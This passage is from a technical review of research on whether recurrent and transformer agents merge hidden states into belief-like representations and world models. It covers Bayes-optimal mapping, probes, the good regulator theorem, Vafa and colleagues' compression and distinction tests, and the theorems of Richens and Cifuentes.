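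Walking to the junction and turning correctly requires far less information. Merging the 102 task states by behaviour leaves four groups, a corridor group and a junction group for each side. If the agent visits all the states equally often, identifying the group takes about 1.14 bits. Nearly all the rest is information about position, which these networks need because they learn action values. With the discount factor of 0.98, the best value rises from 1.46 at the start to 4 at the junction. Lambrechts and colleagues expect similar results from policy-gradient agents, but a policy loss alone does not require the position.

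The correlation with return may also arise because the histories came from each agent's own behaviour. An agent that stays near the start encounters few different beliefs, so its mutual information would be low even if its memory was good. Testing all the agents on the same histories would remove this effect.

Lambrechts and colleagues then added one or four variables that drift at random and don't affect the reward, and gave the agent noisy observations of them. As a GRU agent learned, the mutual information between its hidden state and the belief about the original task rose, while the mutual information with the belief about the added variables fell. In the T-maze, both trends continued long after the agent had reached the best policy. With four added variables, however, the hidden state still held more information about them than about the maze after training, because they vary so much.

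A network's hidden state can have high mutual information with the belief even if the network has not merged histories that lead to the same belief. A network that stored every history in a separate hidden state would reach the maximum, because the history determines the belief. Detecting these duplicate states requires testing whether the belief also determines the hidden state.

### Mapping a network onto a Bayes-optimal agent

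Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested both directions in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020). In meta-training, an agent learns from many short tasks drawn from one family. For example, each episode may use a coin with a different bias, which the agent has to infer from the tosses as it predicts the next one. The hidden variable is the bias, and the belief about it depends only on the numbers of heads and tails. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the best predicted probability of heads after $H$ heads and $T$ tails is $(H+1)/(H+T+2)$.

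Mikulik and colleagues trained LSTMs in 20-step episodes on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two sources of random reward. For each task, they could compute a Bayes-optimal agent, which keeps only the counts or averages it needs. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like these agents.

To compare the internal states, they fed both agents the same inputs and trained a small network $\phi$ to map the states of one agent to those of the other. Two measures show how well the mapping works:

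- **State dissimilarity** is the mean squared distance between the mapped state and the state that the other agent was actually in.
- **Output dissimilarity** compares the outputs before and after mapping. For predictions, it measures how far the two sets of probabilities diverge, and for bandits it is the difference in reward.

If both measures are low in both directions, each agent can simulate the other. The two directions detect different problems, as the table shows for exact mappings between states:

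| Relation between hidden states and beliefs | Network to Bayes | Bayes to network |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden state for each belief | Works | Works |
| Several hidden states for one belief | Works | Fails |
| One hidden state for several beliefs | Fails | Works |

The sequences heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads have the same counts, so they put the Bayes-optimal agent in the same state. If the network gives them different vectors, $\phi$ can send both vectors to that one Bayesian state. If $\phi$ instead went from Bayesian states to network states, it would have to send one state to two vectors, which no function can do. If the two vectors are equally common and 2 apart, the mapping with the lowest squared error sends that state to their midpoint, at a distance of 1 from each. The network may never reach this midpoint, so its output there could also be wrong.

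Mapping the trained networks onto the Bayes-optimal agents gave low state dissimilarity on almost all tasks and low output dissimilarity, but mapping the agents onto the networks often gave an output dissimilarity too large to ignore. Mikulik and colleagues conclude that the networks probably keep several hidden states for the same belief, and note that nothing in the training forces them to keep as few as possible. The redundant states in van Rossem and Saxe's parity network are a simpler example.

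The reverse mapping had another disadvantage. Mikulik and colleagues reduced each hidden state to its two to four main directions of variation before fitting the mapping. To put a Bayesian state into the network, they set those directions from the mapping and every other direction to its average. The main directions covered between 88 and 97 per cent of the variance after training, but the rest may affect the output. Replacing the rest with averages could therefore cause some of the failure, even in a network without redundant states. Measuring the distance between hidden states after reordered sequences, such as the two above, would test for redundancy directly.

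Success in the forward direction is also weaker evidence than it seems, because even untrained networks had low state dissimilarity on the bandit tasks. Mikulik and colleagues suggest that a large random network tends to give every history its own path through the hidden space, so a flexible mapping can recover the counts from that path.

Later work has brought networks closer to a two-way match. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025), Kuo, Dabney and colleagues repeated the comparison with a network that learns its memory by predicting the next observation and reward. The reward signal trains only a separate policy network that reads this memory. On a two-armed bandit, this agent and a conventional one both came close to the best possible reward, but the predictive agent's compressed memory had the lowest state and output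 dissimilarity in both directions. Kuo and colleagues report better matches to the belief across a wide range of tasks, including some where the hidden variable changes during the episode.

Prediction may not be the only cause of the merging. The predictive agent's loss also penalises encoding more information than necessary, which by itself favours merging histories with the same belief. Training the same agent without the penalty would show how much each contributes.

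In some tasks, it is hard for an agent to learn what to remember from reward alone. In one of Kuo and colleagues' bandits, one of ten arms gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. An eleventh arm gives at most 1, but the amount identifies the best arm, so that 0.3 means arm 3. Choosing the eleventh arm is worthwhile only if the agent remembers this information and uses it. The conventional agent struggled on tasks that required it to seek information in this way, while the predictive agent learned a good policy and a hidden state that matched the belief well.

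### Networks that learn only to estimate value

In the bandits, the agent's choices affect what it observes. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, removed this complication by training networks that only estimate future reward and take no actions. They used tasks from experiments on mice, in which an odour precedes a drop of liquid by 1.2 to 2.8 seconds. The reward always arrives in Task 1 but is omitted on 10 per cent of trials in Task 2, so during a long wait in Task 2 a mouse cannot be sure whether a reward is still coming.

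With time divided into steps of 0.2 seconds, the task has 25 hidden states, and the belief $b$ is a list of 25 probabilities, one for each state. Value is a single number, the weighted sum $\sum_k V(k)\,b(k)$, where $V(k)$ is the value of hidden state $k$. A network could in principle track this sum without tracking all 25 probabilities.

Hennig and colleagues trained 12 GRU networks with 50 units on each task, then looked for a linear map from the hidden state to the belief. The table gives the share of the belief's variance that the map explained on new trials:

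| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Task 2 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

Training on value thus made the hidden states more like beliefs, although a linear map still could not recover a good part of the belief from them. Smaller networks encoded less of the belief. Some with only two units still learned to estimate value accurately, but their hidden states matched the belief much less well. Accurate value estimates are therefore poor evidence that a network encodes the full belief.

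Hennig and colleagues compared the trained networks with untrained ones, in which they left the recurrent weights at random values and fitted only a linear readout. With a suitable scale for the random weights, the untrained networks estimated value nearly as well as the trained ones, and a linear map could also recover the belief from their activity. A random network's activity keeps changing in a complicated way long after each input, so a readout can use it to estimate how much time has passed.

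The trained and untrained networks differed in when their hidden states merged. In Task 2, the latest possible reward comes 14 steps after the odour. If no reward has come by then, the belief returns to the waiting state, where it would be if there had been no recent odour. After a reward, the belief returns there in about 10 steps, the shortest possible gap between trials. The hidden state should therefore take longer to settle after an odour than after a reward, and it did in every trained network. In the untrained networks that estimated value best, it took about 200 steps to settle after an odour and, on average, just as long after a reward.

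In Task 1, the reward is never missing, so the training data do not determine when the trace of an odour should disappear. The networks' traces varied more in Task 1, and all of them lasted longer than any in Task 2.

A second experiment showed that a network can keep a distinction for only as long as training requires. Rewards were small or large in blocks of five trials, and the network had to infer the current block from the last reward. After training, the hidden state settled in a different place for each block and stayed there through every delay that occurred in training. When Hennig and colleagues left the network without input for much longer, both hidden states drifted to the same point. Someone who tested the network only after very long delays would wrongly conclude that it did not distinguish the blocks.

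### Belief geometry

Researchers have since studied how a network arranges different beliefs in its hidden space, not just whether it holds them. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers to predict the next symbol of random processes. One process has three hidden states, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can occur form a fractal. A linear map plus a constant reproduced this fractal from the activations of an LSTM or a transformer. The same fit to randomly initialized networks had a much larger error.

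For other processes, no finite set of hidden states can generate the data exactly, but a few numbers from the mathematics of quantum states are enough for prediction. The arrangement of the trained networks' activations matched these numbers. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports related patterns in language models, though they are weaker in the first 250 tokens of a sequence.

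This arrangement makes it safer to merge nearby states. If $F$ is any sequence of future symbols, its probability given the history is

$$P(F \mid \text{history}) = \sum_s b(s)\,P(F \mid s),$$

so a small change in the belief can change the probability of $F$ only slightly. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) makes the same point for a more general class of processes.

In the maze with signs, beliefs of 0.51 and 0.49 that left is correct are close together but lead to opposite turns. Merging them does little harm, because with a reward of 1 for the correct turn, choosing the less likely turn lowers the average reward by only 0.02. In the earlier network with two hidden numbers, L1 and R1 were also 0.02 apart, but merging them would have lost the cue completely. A clustering tolerance is therefore easier to justify after mapping hidden states to beliefs than in the network's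 original coordinates. The three-state process has infinitely many possible beliefs, so an extracted machine would still only approximate it.

An agent that learns from reward can need less of the belief about hidden variables than a network that predicts every symbol. This difference is clearest when researchers change what the agent can do with the information.

### Remembering a partner's abilities

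Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, made such a change in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two players prepare and serve soup together. The partner's hidden variables are how fast it prepares ingredients and how fast it serves. The agent, a GRU with 128 units, receives reward only for the soup and has to infer these speeds from what happens in the kitchen.

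The experiment had three training conditions. In the full condition, the agent met many different partners and could choose which job each partner did. The single-partner agent met only one partner. The non-influential agent met the full range of partners but could not choose their jobs, so knowing their speeds was less useful to it.

For each condition, Mon-Williams and colleagues collected hidden states from 4,600 episodes, covering 46 partners in 5 kitchen layouts with 20 random seeds for each combination. They averaged the hidden states from the start of each episode up to a given step and trained linear probes on these averages to identify the partner's speed at each job.

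At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than a baseline trained on random numbers. Their accuracy then rose in all three conditions. It was highest in the full condition and lowest in the non-influential one, where it was even lower than for the agent trained with a single partner.

The agents' behaviour fits the probe results. Agents from the full condition did better with unfamiliar partners than single-partner agents or agents without memory, and they more often gave a partner the job the partner was faster at. But when Mon-Williams and colleagues made the agent faster, it learned a policy that did not depend on the partner's abilities.

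These results support the view that agents keep more information about a hidden variable when it affects their decisions. The "only" in the title is stronger than the probe results support, since probe accuracy rose during the episode even for the non-influential agent. The single-partner agent's hidden state also carried information about partners' speeds, although that agent had never needed to tell partners apart. Some of this information is probably a by-product of observing the partner, like the belief information in Hennig and colleagues' untrained networks.

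The agents also observe different things in different conditions. An agent that can assign jobs can try its partner at both early on. The non-influential agent's partner changes jobs halfway through the episode, so until then the agent has no direct evidence of the partner's speed at the second job. In the full condition, a fast server also does more serving, which alone could help a probe identify the partner. Feeding the same recorded observations to all the networks would separate differences in what they retain from differences in what they observe.

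The 20 seeds vary the starting position of an episode, not the trained network. For their main agents, Mon-Williams and colleagues kept the best of five training runs in each layout, so the results may not hold for a typical run. They trained and tested the probes on different episodes with the same partners. The probe results therefore show that the hidden states differ between these partners, but not that the states encode speed in a way that extends to new partners.

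In another experiment, the partner's strengths reversed halfway through the episode. Soup production fell, then recovered as the agent changed the partner's job. In a two-dimensional projection, the hidden states moved from the region for the first kind of partner roughly into the region for the second. Histories with different first partners therefore seem to lead to similar hidden states once only the current partner matters. The projection can hide small differences, so a probe for the first partner's speeds, applied late in the episode, would show whether the hidden states still encode them.

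## What the groups show about a model of the world

Merged hidden states can look like parts of a world model, but researchers use that term for many things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators among them, and notes that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. For an agent, the useful meaning of the term is internal structure from which one can recover the consequences of actions.

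Groups of hidden states can support weaker or stronger claims about whether an agent has a model of the world. The weakest claim is that the groups correlate with task states. A stronger claim is that transitions between groups match transitions in the task. The strongest is that the agent uses the groups and the transitions between them to predict or plan.

### From correlation to use

A decoder can establish a correlation if it beats the same decoder on an untrained network and still works when tested only on situations that call for the same action. Hennig and colleagues provided evidence of this kind when they decoded beliefs from their value networks. But a correlation describes single moments and does not show how one group leads to another.

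Groups preserve the task's transitions if, under every action, any two task states in the same group have the same probability of leading to each group. This is the definition of a bisimulation without its condition on rewards. One can then predict the next group from the current group and the action alone. If a network has several hidden states for one task state, one instead needs a map from hidden states to task states that meets a corresponding requirement.

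The four groups that minimization found in the maze fail this test. "Forward" takes L0 to L1, which is in the same group, but takes L1 to L2, which is not. Knowing only that the agent is in {L0, L1} therefore isn't enough to predict whether "forward" will reach the junction. The network can still update its hidden state correctly because it does so after receiving "corridor" or "junction", which supplies the missing information. So the smallest correct machine can keep track of the maze without being able to predict it.

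Grouping the six states by position alone preserves the transitions, but an agent with only those groups would have to guess the turn. Putting every state, including the end of the episode, into a single group also preserves the transitions, but it predicts nothing of interest. Knowing that a grouping preserves transitions is therefore informative only if we also know which distinctions the groups keep.

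Evidence that the agent uses the structure has to come from interventions. Replacing L1's hidden state with R1's changes the turn at the junction, so the agent uses the cue. But it could be following a fixed rule from cue to turn, or planning by comparing the consequences of the two turns. To test which, one could let the agent discover, without any reward, a door from position 1 straight into the left arm. An agent that plans should take this shortcut the next time it sees the cue L, whereas one with a fixed rule should keep walking to the junction until rewards change its habits.

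In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) report planning-like behaviour in recurrent agents that have no separate planning component. The agents foraged in a large arena but could see only a small window of it. They first explored in widening loops and later returned to food patches by direct routes. To look for plans, the researchers trained linear decoders to predict an agent's past and future positions from its 512-unit hidden state.

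Direct returns to places out of sight are good evidence of spatial memory. Decoding a future position is weaker evidence of planning, because habits also make the future predictable. In the maze, a decoder could predict from the hidden state for L1 that the agent will soon be in the left arm, even if the network stores only the cue. Some of the foraging agents also had an extra loss that trained the hidden state to predict their current position, so a decoder's success with them would partly reflect that training. Removing the loss hurt performance in large arenas but not in small ones.

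### The good regulator theorem

A well-known argument from cybernetics would make such tests unnecessary, because it infers a model from success alone. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a system in state $s$ and a regulator that responds with an event $r$. Together these determine an outcome $z = \psi(r,s)$. The probabilities of the system's states are fixed, and the regulator consists of a probability $p(r \mid s)$ for each response in each state. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome,

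$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z)\log p(z),$$

which is lowest when the outcome is always the same.

All the responses that an optimal regulator uses in a given state $s$ must have the same outcome. If it sometimes used $r_1$, giving outcome $z_1$, and sometimes $r_2$, giving a different outcome $z_2$, then shifting a little probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction makes $p(z_1)$ and $p(z_2)$ more unequal, would lower the entropy, so the regulator would not be optimal. We can therefore keep one response for each state and drop the rest, which leaves a function $h$ from system states to responses. Conant and Ashby call the regulator a model because its responses are the system's states mapped through $h$.

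The function may merge almost anything. In the maze, it groups only by current action, which loses the cue. If a single response gives the same outcome in every state, $h$ can even be constant. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection and does not accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model.

Another oddity is that an agent that always acts incorrectly in the maze counts as a model, just like one that always acts correctly. If the outcomes are "correct" and "incorrect", both agents produce outcomes with zero entropy, so both are optimal regulators under the entropy criterion.

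Conant and Ashby were open about how much depends on definitions. They note that "model" can have about as many meanings as "isomorphism", and that regulators which are equally successful but more complicated than necessary need not be models. One of the definitions they list does require matching transitions. It applies to two machines with update rules $\delta$ and $\delta'$, and requires maps $h_1$ on states and $h_2$ on inputs such that

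$$h_1\big(\delta(s,i)\big) = \delta'\big(h_1(s),\, h_2(i)\big).$$

Their theorem does not establish this relation because it concerns the regulator's responses, not its internal states. It therefore has no bearing on which hidden states a network merges.

### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) reintroduce the internal states in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Their agent is a deterministic Moore machine. In state $x$ it takes the action $r(x)$, receives an observation $o$ and moves to state $u(x,o)$. An observer decides which combinations of agent state $x$ and environment state $y$ are good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set $K$ of good combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it.

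The observer can then attribute a belief to each agent state, namely the set of environment states that can accompany it:

$$B(x) = \{\, y : (x,y) \in K \,\}$$

Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs update consistently. If the agent's action can lead from a state in $B(x)$ to a next state that fits the new observation $o$, then that next state is in $B(u(x,o))$. The new belief may also contain other states, which allows for forgetting. The converse also holds, so an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having consistent beliefs under which its goal is always satisfied.

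A network that merges L0 and L1 fits this scheme. While it is in the merged state, its belief is {L0, L1}. If it goes forward and receives "corridor", only L1 remains possible, which the belief {L0, L1} still includes. If it receives "junction", only L2 remains. The beliefs are consistent even though the groups don't preserve the maze's transitions.

The theorem also covers agents with almost no memory. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state. It holds the door open, so an observer can attribute to it an unchanging belief about the door. They call this interpretation trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. A maze agent that always turns left is similar to the doorstop. If every maze has the cue L, it never makes a mistake, and an observer who restricts $K$ to those mazes can attribute to it a permanent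 belief that the cue was L.

In this theorem, the observer's description supplies the environment's transitions. The agent's states only have to be compatible with them, so the result does not imply that anyone could recover the transitions from the agent. Virgo and colleagues accept this. They hold that a model is part of an interpretation and depends on the observer's choice of the agent's boundary, its goal and the set $K$, but they regard the patterns that make an interpretation possible as real properties of the system.

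### Compression and distinction

If a task has a known finite automaton, researchers can test a network's outputs against it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues do this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) for transformers trained to predict the next item, or token, of a sequence. They first show why checking only the next token can mislead.

One example is a variant of Connect Four that continues until the board is full. The board has seven columns, and a player can move in any column that isn't full. A predictor that always gives each column a probability of one seventh has no information about the state of the board, yet with 1,000 rows it predicts a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states. This is because two different boards usually allow the same moves for a long time.

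Longer continuations are therefore necessary, as in the Myhill–Nerode criterion. Let $L(q)$ be the set of valid continuations from state $q$, and $L_m(x)$ the set of those the network accepts after history $x$. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the network gives each token a probability above a threshold, normally 0.01.

The compression test uses two histories that end in the same state. Vafa and colleagues sample up to 30 continuations that the network accepts after one history and check whether it also accepts them after the other. The pair scores 0 if the network rejects any of them and 1 otherwise.

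The distinction test uses histories $x_1$ and $x_2$ that end in different states $q_1$ and $q_2$. The boundary $B$ contains the shortest continuations that are valid from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, and $B_m$ is the corresponding set according to the network. The two scores are

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap (L_m(x_1) \setminus L_m(x_2))|}{|B|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap (L(q_1) \setminus L(q_2))|}{|B_m|}.$$

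Recall is the share of the true differences that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are real.

In the maze example, a network learns sequences such as "L, forward, forward, left". The histories "L, forward" and "R, forward" end in L1 and R1, respectively. Both can be followed by "forward", so checking only the next token doesn't distinguish them. But "forward, left" is valid only after the first history, so it belongs to the boundary. If the agent may also wait, "L, forward" and "L, wait, forward" both end in L1, and the compression test compares their continuations.

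### Taxi rides and Othello

Vafa and colleagues built their main dataset from taxi rides in Manhattan. Each sequence gives an origin and a destination, followed by directions such as "east" or "north". The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination. They trained networks on shortest routes, on shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths, and on random walks.

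| Training routes | Valid next turn | Current intersection decoded | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new origin-destination pairs. A linear decoder identified the current intersection from the network's activations 91 per cent of the time. Yet the network passed the compression test for only a tenth of the sampled states. Evidently, a network's activations can correlate strongly with the task's states even when its continuations do not fit those states.

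Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes, using real streets wherever possible. The map contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would have to pass over neighbouring streets. As a control, they corrupted correct routes at the network's error rate and reconstructed a map from those. That map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just random mistakes.

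They then introduced detours. At each step, with some probability, they replaced the network's turn with another legal one that still left a route to the destination. The network trained on shortest routes completed 99 per cent of trips without detours but only 69 per cent when the probability of a replacement was 1 per cent. The training sequences average about 40 tokens, so at that rate about a third of trips of typical length would include a replacement. Most of the trips with a detour therefore seem to have failed. The random-walk network did much better with detours.

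The network may fail because it lacks a coherent map, or because it has one but loses track of its position after a wrong turn, which never occurs in the shortest routes it was trained on. Decoding the current intersection after detours would help distinguish these explanations.

The training data has an even clearer effect in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing networks, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games. The detour columns give the share of games that stayed legal when random legal moves replaced the network's own at the stated rate.

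| Training games | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal, 1% detours | Legal, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Synthetic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Both networks played every game legally without detours, and a check of next moves hardly distinguished them.

### What outputs reveal about hidden states

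These tests examine outputs, and transformers carry no hidden state from step to step. In a recurrent network, identical hidden vectors produce identical outputs under the same inputs, so a network that fails the compression test on two histories must have different vectors for them. A network that passes may also have different vectors, like the redundant ones in van Rossem and Saxe's parity network.

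If a network distinguishes two histories by accepting different continuations after them, the hidden vectors for those histories must differ. If it fails to distinguish them, the vectors may have merged, or they may differ in a way that does not affect the outputs.

The compression score is also very strict. Suppose two histories have almost the same continuations, and each token has a 0.1 per cent chance of falling on different sides of the threshold. With 30 continuations of 20 tokens each, and independent errors, the pair would pass only about 55 per cent of the time. A low score can therefore come from many tiny discrepancies as well as from a badly wrong map. For the taxi networks, the reconstructed streets and the detours make tiny discrepancies a less plausible explanation.

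Low recall could also result from imitating shortest routes. A perfect imitator would give almost no probability to a legal but roundabout turn, so it would reject many valid continuations even if it had a complete map. This objection applies less to compression, because the shortest route onward is the same however the taxi reached the intersection.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, examines how a trained network adapts to new tasks. Its inductive-bias probe fine-tunes the network on small datasets in which the answer depends only on the task state, then checks how the network generalizes to new inputs. A network organized around the task's states should treat inputs alike if they share a state and be able to treat them differently if they do not. A transformer that predicted planetary orbits well did not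 recover Newton's law of gravitation when the researchers fine-tuned it to predict forces. In Othello, networks tended to treat different boards alike when they allowed the same next moves, which is close to grouping by action. The probe's results depend on the fine-tuning as well as the original network, so a failure doesn't prove that the original network lacked the relevant information.

### Competence at many goals

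In the main positive result, Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent can pursue many different goals, one can recover an approximate transition model from its policy, whatever the agent's architecture or training.

They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which transition probabilities never change and every state is reachable from every other. The agent observes the full state and acts deterministically. It receives a goal, which consists of a series of sub-goals or a choice between several such series. The depth of a goal is the length of its longest series. For every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent must succeed with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. The recovered probability $\hat P$ of any transition then differs from the true probability $P$ by at most

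$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof uses the agent's choices between goals to estimate the probability of an event. Suppose a stiff door opens with probability 0.7 when the agent pushes it. The agent may aim for at most $r$ openings in ten pushes, or for more than $r$. At $r = 6$, "at most" succeeds with probability 0.35, so an optimal agent chooses "more than". At $r = 7$, "at most" succeeds with probability 0.62, so the agent switches to it. The switch at seven out of ten shows that the door opens with probability of about 0.7. A suboptimal agent may switch a little early or late, which is why $\delta$ appears in the bound.

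For a transition with probability 0.5 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the bound is 0.24 at depth 11, 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.024 at depth 1,001. The bound is looser relative to the probability when a transition is rare. If the true probability is 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.005, or five times the probability.

Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's assumption. Even so, the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the greatest depth at which the agent still did well on average.

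The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents. If every goal must be met immediately after the first action, an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to succeed. Given two actions, it makes the same choice whether their chances of success are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.49. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for such goals, nobody can use its policy to narrow down the transition probabilities at all.

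The theorem firmly supports the claim that competence at enough varied goals requires information about transitions. The result is less surprising given the goals in the proof, since choosing between "at most $r$ openings" and "more than $r$" comes close to answering a question about the probability. Richens and colleagues add that the theorem does not show whether the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem also does not apply directly to an agent in the cue-and-corridor maze, which pursues a single goal.

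### Hidden task states and random policies

The original proof requires a fully observed environment, whereas recurrent agents mostly work without one. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes this assumption and also allows the agent to act at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. With $L = \log\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}$, the bound for an agent that can handle goals of depth $2n+1$ becomes

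$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)L}{n}} + \frac{2L}{3n} + \frac{1}{n}.$$

For a probability of 0.5 and $\delta = 0.1$, the guaranteed error at depth 201 is about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for a deterministic agent under the earlier theorem.

Cifuentes also simplifies the goals for deterministic agents. In the original proof, a goal such as "exactly five openings in ten pushes" can be met by 252 orders of success and failure. Cifuentes uses only two alternatives at a time, such as $r$ openings in a row or $k$ failures in a row. The agent's choice shows which of $P^r$ and $(1-P)^k$ is larger, and enough choices determine $P$ with an error of order $\log n / n$.

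The extension to partial observability is odd, as Cifuentes points out, because it holds even if every state produces the same observation. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. After choosing an alternative with its first action, an optimal agent can move at random until it has reached the relevant state and tried the relevant action often enough, which will eventually happen, though the agent may have no way to tell that it has achieved the goal.

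Such an agent needs no memory of where it is. Its network could have the same hidden state at every step after the first, and we could still recover the full transition model from its choices. The information would be in the weights that turn a goal into a first action. So even completely merged hidden states are not evidence against a model of this kind.

The result depends on how the goals are stated. Cifuentes notes that if they refer to observations instead of true states, an optimal agent need not know the underlying transitions. This is clear when all states look the same. Which transitions can still be recovered with such goals is an open question. The theorem might also not hold with a penalty for slow success, because moving at random would no longer be optimal.

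### What the groups leave undetermined

Groups come from recordings of the agent's own behaviour, which cover only part of the task. A trained maze agent never turns in the corridor, so its recorded hidden states contain no evidence of what would happen if it did. The two readings of Pong similarly arose from combinations of memory and screen that never occurred in play. Training data limit the network itself in a similar way. Among the taxi networks, the one trained on random walks had a distinction recall of 1.00, while those trained on shortest routes reached at most 0.24. The random-walk network also had the most training data. However, the network trained on altered lengths was the same size, at 1.5 billion parameters, and had ten times as many routes as the one trained on plain shortest routes, yet did little better than the latter.

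The results also depend on the chosen resolution. The random-walk network scored 100 per cent on compression with continuations of a single turn, but 50 per cent with the full boundary. Groups of hidden vectors similarly depend on the clustering tolerance, as in the maze network whose cue signal is only ±0.01.

An analyst also compares the groups with a list of task states drawn up in advance. If the list for the maze included only the position, the four behaviour-equivalent groups would seem to merge positions 0 and 1 and to split position 2 for no reason. Adding the cued side to the list explains the split. Richens and colleagues observe that when researchers train a decoder to match activations with such a list, it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the decoder or both together. Their own method needs no decoder, but it still needs a list of states in which to express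 the goals.

A distinction missing from the hidden state may be available elsewhere in the network. In the maze with a sign at the junction, a network can safely merge L1 and R1 because its weights connect each sign to the correct turn. The hidden state holds what the agent remembers of the current episode, while the weights hold most of what it has learned about the task in general.

Some task states have identical histories, as L1 and R1 would if the maze never showed the cue, so no network could distinguish them. They merge because of the observations, and we can't infer anything from the merger about the network's training or design.

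### Reading a family of tasks from one state

Whether a set of groups is rich enough to serve as a model depends on the questions that one wants to answer from it. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, make this precise. Given a family $\mathcal{H}$ of tasks, they treat two inputs as equivalent if every task in the family has the same answer for both:

$$x \sim x' \iff h(x) = h(x') \ \text{ for every } h \in \mathcal{H}$$

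The resulting groups are the coarsest that suffice for every task in the family. If a representation merges two inputs that some task treats differently, no readout can do that task correctly for both. Adding tasks can split groups but never merge them.

In the maze, three questions lead to three different groupings:

| What one must be able to read from the hidden state | Groups required | Number |
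|---|---|---|
| The correct action now | {L0, L1, R0, R1}, {L2}, {R2} | 3 |
| The above, and the correct turn at the junction | {L0, L1}, {R0, R1}, {L2}, {R2} | 4 |
| The above, and the number of steps to the junction | {L0}, {L1}, {L2}, {R0}, {R1}, {R2} | 6 |

If each task in the family is to give the correct action after one particular sequence of future inputs, the required groups are those of the Myhill–Nerode criterion. A model for planning must handle a larger family of tasks, which includes predicting the observations and rewards that would follow any sequence of actions. In the maze, this takes all six groups. Four groups are enough for correct behaviour, but a planner can't use them to determine whether the next step forward reaches the junction.

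Success at the original task does not show which larger families of tasks a representation can support. Meng and colleagues compared nine pairs of image classifiers that performed almost equally well on their original task, with an average gap of 0.0036. One network in each pair had also learned to preserve distinctions that later tasks would need. When new readouts were trained on only a few labelled examples, these networks scored 0.17 higher on average. With full training data, the advantage shrank to 0.02, and its confidence interval included zero. None of the networks were recurrent, so the experiments illustrate the theory but do not show how often recurrent agents preserve more than their task requires.

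Keeping a distinction is also not enough if its encoding varies from one input to the next. In another experiment, Meng and colleagues applied a different reversible change of coordinates to each input. This lost no information, but the score of a shared readout fell from 0.41 to 0.015. Undoing the changes restored the score.

A recurrent network can create a similar problem by itself. Suppose the maze always has the same length and a network stores the cue in one number, which changes sign at every step. L0 and R1 are then both +1, while R0 and L1 are both −1. The network can still turn correctly because it always reaches the junction after the same number of steps. Anyone who grouped its corridor states would find each cue in both groups and might conclude that the network had lost the cue, even though the hidden state and the step number together determine it.
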